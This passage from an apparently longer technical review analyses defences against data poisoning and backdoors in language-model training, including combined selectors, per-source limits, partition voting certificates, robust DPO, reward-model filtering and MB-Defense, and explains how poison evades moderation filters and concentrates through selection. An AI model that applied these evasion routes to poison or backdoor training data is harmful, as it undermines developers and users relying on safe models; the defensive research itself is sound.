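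Sampling may reduce quality only slightly, since Wettig and colleagues got more consistent results with τ at 2 than by taking only the top texts. However, they introduced it to improve training data, and an attacker who knows the scheme can still make up for a lower chance of selection by submitting more poison. Random selection removes the attacker's advantage but also gives up any benefit of ranking, which Pandia and colleagues found to be small or absent in their tests.

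### Several selectors together

If a developer keeps only examples that pass two selectors, poison has to satisfy both. This sounds like a clear gain, but clean data has to pass both as well. Suppose selector A passes 90% of the poison and 30% of the clean data, while selector B passes 50% of the poison and 30% of the clean data. If the two decisions are independent and poison is rare, the enrichments are

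A alone: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3

A and B: (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.30) = 5

The second selector removes half of the remaining poison but more than two-thirds of the remaining clean data, so the concentration of poison rises. Adding a selector lowers the concentration only if it removes a larger share of the poison than of the clean data.

The best selectors to combine are therefore those that use different criteria. Adding QuRater to DataMan would probably do little against Bi-QSTO, because its poison ranks well with both. Adding LESS to a difficulty score should work much better against false facts, since LESS kept only about 1% of the false-fact poison that Ren and colleagues tested.

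Each extra selector also discards more data. Two independent selectors that each pass 30% leave 9% of the pool. To keep 30% overall, the developer would have to let each one pass about 55%, and a looser cut-off is easier for an attacker to meet.

Researchers have tested adaptive attacks on several filters. Koh and colleagues required each attack to succeed against five filters, each run separately, so using several filters doesn't guarantee safety. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a defence that scores each image with both the suspect model and CLIP. Its adaptive tests used fainter triggers and images that mix features from different classes to mislead CLIP. The defence missed many poisoned images, mostly ones with weak triggers, but caught most of those with strong triggers. A similar test for language models would need poison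 tuned for two selectors with conflicting preferences.

### Limits on each source

A developer can also limit how many selected examples come from any one user, website or data vendor. An attacker who needs k surviving examples under a limit of m per source needs at least k/m sources. For 250 examples and a limit of five, the attacker needs at least 50 accounts or websites.

The limit has to be a fixed number of examples rather than a percentage. In a selected set of 100,000 examples, a 1% limit allows 1,000 from one source, which could be enough for a simple backdoor. The developer should also apply the limit after ranking, because if they apply it only before, the selector can still fill the final set with one source's examples.

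Limiting how many examples each source can contribute lowers quality more when the good data comes from only a few sources. A limit of five per user might do little harm to a large collection of conversations, but the same limit per vendor would exclude almost everything from a specialist supplier. The developer also needs reliable records of where each example came from, which can be lost when someone merges several public datasets. The limit does little against an attacker who can create accounts cheaply.

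Per-class limits face a similar problem. A limit of ten images per class would have cut ALA's poison in the first batch from about 48 images to at most ten, but the developer could have applied it only after paying for the labels. Requiring a minimum number of images from each class could increase the amount of poison selected, which is why Zhao and Wressnegger avoided balancing classes.

The main experiments on ALA and Bi-QSTO used a single pool with no limit per source, so the argument for such limits depends on this arithmetic and on how hard it is for an attacker to pass as many independent contributors.

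### Scoring for safety as well as quality

Quality ratings don't measure what an example would teach a model. A developer could add a safety score that penalises examples whose gradients resemble those of known harmful data. Bi-QSTO's attacker searches for text with that resemblance, so the score would work directly against the attack.

Li, Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the signal exists. They compared the gradients of harmful and harmless examples in each layer of a model. The two groups partly overlapped in the lower layers, became easier to separate in the middle layers and were largely distinct in the upper layers. But some high-quality examples resembled harmful data mainly in the lower and middle layers. A score that averages over the whole model, or checks only the upper layers, might miss these examples.

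To pass such a score, a poisoned example's gradient would need a low cosine with the developer's harmful direction. If the developer rejects every example with a cosine above 0.1, each one that remains can push the model in that direction by at most a tenth of its gradient's length. An attacker whose poison previously had a cosine of 0.5 would need about five times as many examples for the same push, or examples with larger gradients. The attacker could also aim for a kind of harm that the developer's examples don't cover.

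The Bi-Anchor results showed that the comparison needs safe examples as well as harmful ones. Even with both, that method often picked out lists and mathematics problems, so a developer who removed every high-scoring example could lose useful mathematics data.

Checking the text itself takes less compute than calculating gradients, but Virus and Bi-QSTO have both got past moderation models that check text. A gradient-based score should be harder to evade because it measures something closer to the effect the attacker needs. Researchers could test how much harder by adding a low safety penalty as a third requirement in Bi-QSTO and measuring how much harm its poison still does.

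## What protection remains if some poison is selected?

A developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers by vote, which guarantees that a small number of poisoned examples can't change an answer. Selecting the data before splitting it weakens this guarantee and can remove it. Developers can also use preference training that tolerates wrong labels, or remove backdoors after training. Both work in some tests, but those tests did not include a selector that concentrates the poison.

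### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The basic method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. The developer assigns every training example to a part of the data, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of parts and used the remainder.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part. The order of the data and the random seed are fixed, so the same part always produces the same model.
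3. Each model classifies the test input, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to its closest rival, the winner's lead falls by two. The number of changes that the vote is certain to withstand is therefore

ρ = ⌊(votes for winner − votes for rival − t) / 2⌋

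where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 if it would go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer uses the rival that gives the lowest result.

Suppose 100 models vote 60–40, and ties go to the class with the lower number. If the winner has the lower number, ρ is 20 / 2 = 10, because the winner would still win the 50–50 tie that ten changes could produce. If the rival has the lower number, ρ is 19 / 2 rounded down, or 9. An edited example counts as two changes because the new version may belong to a different part, so a ρ of 10 protects against ten added examples but only five edited ones.

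The developer doesn't need clean data to calculate this guarantee. If models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 60–40 and the attacker added no more than nine examples, training on the clean data would have produced the same answer. The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it therefore protects against backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

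The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. The last column below gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and guaranteed.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

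Nine changes are 0.018% of CIFAR-10. Many of the image-classifier attacks described earlier used hundreds of times as much poison, so this guarantee would not have covered them.

Later work has improved the guarantees only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) used overlapping parts and raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a guarantee by up to 3.87 percentage points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the voting models learn as efficiently as possible from little data. This depends on an unproved conjecture, but if it is right, large improvements will have to come from models that need less data.

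The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one changed example is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. Suppose ten models vote 8–2 and ties go to the winner. The standard formula guarantees that the winner survives three changes. If each of the eight models needs at least 50 changed labels before it switches, the attacker needs at least 200 changes to switch the required four, so the guarantee rises to 199. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts and this method than with 1,000 parts and the standard one. The result covers only changed labels, and the main experiments used a mathematical idealisation of extremely wide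 networks.

### Selecting before the split

Levine and Feizi's theorem counts changes to the data that the developer splits. If a selector runs first, the developer splits only the selected data, and the attacker's changes to the original pool may cause a larger number of changes in that data. The bounds in this section are deduced from the theorem, and the closest published analyses cover other guarantees.

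If the selector uses a fixed scoring model and keeps a fixed number of top-ranked examples, an added poisoned example that ranks high enough pushes out the lowest-ranked selected example. The two examples may belong to different parts, so one addition can change two votes. In the 60–40 example, the guarantee falls from ten added examples to five, or from nine to four if ties go to the rival. The guarantee against edited examples stays the same, because an edit still adds at most one example to the selected set and removes at most one.

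This bound no longer holds if the scoring model trains on the candidate pool, because one poisoned example could then slightly change every score. Suppose those changes replace 100 of 10,000 selected examples. If the 100 removed and 100 added examples are spread randomly over 100 parts, they will affect about 87 parts. Most of the models trained on those parts might still vote as before, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. LESS and ABCS both have this problem, because their scoring models train on candidate data.

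Even a fixed scoring model isn't enough protection if the selector compares examples with one another. DEITA, for example, skips near-copies, so a single high-scoring poisoned example could displace many clean examples that resemble it.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed the same kind of failure with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model. They added 256 images to CIFAR-10 that were all near-duplicates of one target image but not of each other. A standard duplicate filter removed these images only if the target was also in the dataset, so two datasets that differed by one example before filtering differed by 256 afterwards. The privacy guarantee applied only to the filtered data. At a theoretical privacy loss of 1, the measured loss for the whole system was at least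 7.5, and at a theoretical loss of 3, it was at least 22.

*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) shows how to correct a privacy guarantee for this effect, using a limit on how much one example can change the pre-processing step. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) makes an argument similar to the one about fixed scores. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the training examples closest to the input, and each poisoned example can replace at most one of them, which changes at most one vote. In partition voting, a replacement can change two votes, because the new example and the one it replaces can affect different models.

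A developer could avoid the problem in two ways. One is to score examples with a fixed model and keep every example above a cut-off set in advance. No example then affects whether another is kept, so the original guarantee holds. The other is to split the pool first and select separately within each part. An added example can then change only its own part, even if the scoring model trains on that part. The theorem holds for any repeatable training procedure within a part, so selection can be the first step of that procedure. But each scoring model would have much less data to learn from.

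Neither change would help against a lot of poison in a small selected set. In the strictest Bi-QSTO test on Llama 2, 91 of the 200 examples DataMan kept were poisoned. Removing the poison from the pool would let 91 clean examples take its place, making 182 changes in total (91 removals and 91 additions). To withstand that many, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 364 votes, which is impossible with only 200 examples to divide among the models.

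### Guarantees for language models

Generated text is harder to protect than a single classification because each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes a method in which all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The paper defines stability as a guarantee that the output can't change at all, and validity as a guarantee that it can't become a particular harmful output.

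Validity, which requires only that a harmful token not win, can tolerate more poison than a guarantee that the winning token stays the same. Suppose 60 models vote for token A, 30 for token B and 10 for a harmful token. Switching 16 votes from A to B would make B win by 46 to 44. To make the harmful token win outright, an attacker would have to switch 26 votes from A to the harmful token, giving it 36 against 34 for A and 30 for B.

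Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a model that chooses software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble of 500 copies call a different valid tool. This is more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo, though the tasks were very different.

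The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% without fine-tuning, so the guarantee can also apply to a wrong choice. The guarantee assumes that the original OLMo model is clean, because poison from pretraining would be in all 500 copies. The researchers had also reduced the dataset to the 150 top tools before splitting it. If they ranked tools by how often they appeared in the data, a few added examples could have moved one tool into the top 150 and pushed another out, removing all of its examples. The figure of 249 doesn't account for changes made to the data before this reduction.

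The 500 models took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor, but generating an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but would require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

The preference-learning experiment divided a public dataset into 20 parts and trained a model on each with DPO. The table shows how often the first token of an answer was guaranteed not to change.

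| Model | 1 change | 9 changes | 9 changes, with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.3% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 91.8% | 22.5% | 53.9% |

The last column uses a method from *Run-Off Election* (2023). After the first vote, every model, including those that voted for something else, chooses between the two leading options. This usually gives the winner a larger lead. With ordinary voting, the guarantee against even one changed example covered only about six tokens on average, much shorter than a typical answer.

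The ensembles did much better against a real attack than their guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models bring up a chosen topic, such as Tesla. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model trained on all the data and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. With the Qwen model and immigration as the topic, the ensemble reduced the success rate from 40.5% to 2.9%.

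This amount of poison is far too large for the guarantee to apply. One possible explanation is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Those examples still made up about 10% of each model's data, but for a backdoor the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share. The attack was not designed for an ensemble, and an attacker could respond by adding more poison.

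### Training that tolerates wrong preference labels

Partition voting greatly increases the compute needed to run a model. Training a single model with a method designed to tolerate some wrong preference labels takes less compute. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that labels are swapped at random at a rate ε below one half.

If the developer knows ε, it is possible to cancel the effect of random swaps on average. Let ℓ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled, and ℓ′ the loss with its two responses swapped. The corrected loss is

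((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

Its average over random swaps equals the loss on the correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible model is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of pairs. The proof covers log-linear models whose original training data includes enough of the relevant cases. The first factor is 1.25 when ε is 10% and 5 when ε is 40%. At 50% it is infinite, because the labels no longer contain any information.

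Selection can push the rate past this limit. Take the earlier example, with gaps centred on 1 for honest pairs and −1 for swapped ones, and suppose a developer keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed gaps:

| Swapped pairs in the pool | Swapped pairs after selection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 61% |

A developer who measured the rate of wrong labels in the original pool and set ε to 10% would correct for far too few of them. At 61%, the attacker's labels are in the majority, and the proof no longer applies. Measuring the rate again after selection would reveal the problem, but only if someone can identify the correct labels.

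The assumption of randomness can fail even without selection. If an attacker swaps the labels of every pair that contains a trigger, the swap rate may be only 1% overall, but it is 100% among triggered pairs, which leaves no honest pairs with the trigger to counteract the swapped ones.

Attackers can also choose the labels that matter most. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal activity into interpretable features and used them to find the preference pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers. Swapping the labels of a few of these pairs greatly reduced the model's safety score but barely changed its score for ordinary chat. A general quality test would probably not have revealed the attack.

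Other robust methods also change how much each pair counts during training. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) does this by adding a parameter to DPO, with the aim of tolerating swapped labels, though the parameter may need tuning for each dataset. The paper also reports that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when individual responses are poor, but that DPO remains vulnerable to wrong labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made their label-swapping attack stronger, so a setting that helps with poor responses can make swapped labels more harmful.

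Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, object that developers rarely know the rate of wrong labels. Their method gives more weight to pairs with large gaps, assuming that small gaps indicate ambiguous labels. This should reduce the influence of a swapped pair while the model still ranks the two responses opposite to the label. But once the model has learned a backdoor, the poisoned pairs can have large gaps, and the method would then give them more weight.

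These changes to the loss do little harm to ordinary performance. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues scored an average of 42.0 on two standard chat benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 40.7 for ordinary DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the scores were 20.3 and 19.9. The benchmarks did not test resistance to an attacker.

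### Allowing for deliberate corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) makes a weaker assumption about the attacker, who can choose a fraction ε of the pairs and change their labels or contents. The method learns a range of reward models that are consistent with the data, then trains the language model to do well under the least favourable of them, so that it does not rely on a high reward that only some of them assign.

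This removes the assumption of randomness, but the guarantee still depends on ε in the training data. If a selector keeps all the poison and a tenth of the pool, ε rises tenfold. The guarantee also requires the data to cover enough of the situations the model might face. Difficulty-based selection can weaken the guarantee by raising ε and by reducing this coverage.

### Agreement among reward models

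Developers can also look for wrong labels by checking whether several reward models agree with them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses two reward models to decide which pairs to keep and which labels to reverse. People agreed with the result for 86% of the kept pairs and 92% of the reversed ones. With a single older reward model, agreement was 69% and 57%.

The gain from a second model depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each model misses 20% of swapped labels and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If they miss the same ones, the second model adds nothing. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses two reward models that check the data each other selects during training and filter out pairs that seem mislabelled. If both models learn from the same poisoned dataset, they may learn the same backdoor and fail to catch each other's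 mistakes. Reward models trained on data from separate sources should give better protection.

Even independent reward models will probably accept poisoned pairs whose preference labels are correct, such as those in DPOison-VL. A filter that reverses labels adds another risk, because an attacker who can mislead both reward models about an honest pair can make the filter itself swap the label.

### Removing a backdoor after training

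Training on clean data is the simplest way to remove a backdoor, but it often fails when the developer doesn't know the trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested it along with their own method, MB-Defense, which has two stages:

1. During instruction tuning, the developer adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words. These examples replace 4% of the data. The model tends to represent the attacker's trigger and the developer's triggers in partly the same way.
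2. The developer then trains the model to give normal answers when their own triggers are present, using 128 clean examples. Because the representations overlap, this also weakens the attacker's backdoor.

Kim and Lee found some evidence for this explanation. After the first stage, the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the developer's random words, and the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour.

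The attacks poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset. They used four triggers (a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a style of paraphrase) and targeted two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing to answer. The table gives the range of attack success across the four triggers, as judged by GPT-4o on 218 instructions.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Clean training only | MB-Defense |
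|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion), insults | 84–96% | 2–95% | 0–1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), refusals | 87–88% | 51–88% | 2–4% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion), insults | 49–88% | 7–80% | 0–1% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion), refusals | 36–89% | 1–87% | 0–2% |

Clean training worked well against the paraphrase trigger in three of the four cases but did little against the sentence-structure trigger. MB-Defense worked against all four triggers, although it reduced the quality of ordinary answers. Qwen 3 followed 90.4% of instructions correctly when trained on clean data, compared with 77% to 89% after an attack and MB-Defense. Some of that loss came from the attack rather than the defense.

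The results depended on how many triggers the developer added. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, four triggers reduced the success rate of the insult attacks to 0.5% or less, but with six triggers it was between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to respond abnormally to anything unusual in the input. One trigger stopped three of the attacks but left the sentence-structure attack with a 99% success rate. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger would have trouble checking whether they had chosen the right number.

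Kim and Lee used existing kinds of attack and did not test one designed to defeat MB-Defense. An attacker who knew the method could try to keep the backdoor's representation separate from those of the developer's triggers. Kim and Lee also did not test several attackers' triggers in the same model, which they list as a limitation.

MB-Defense can't repair a finished model by itself, because its first stage takes place during instruction tuning. A developer who also uses a selector would have to add the defensive examples after selection, since a quality filter would probably discard answers made of random words. The tuning took five to eight hours on four A100 processors, and the second stage took less than another hour. Unlike partition voting, the method produces a single model, so answering a question takes no more computation than before.
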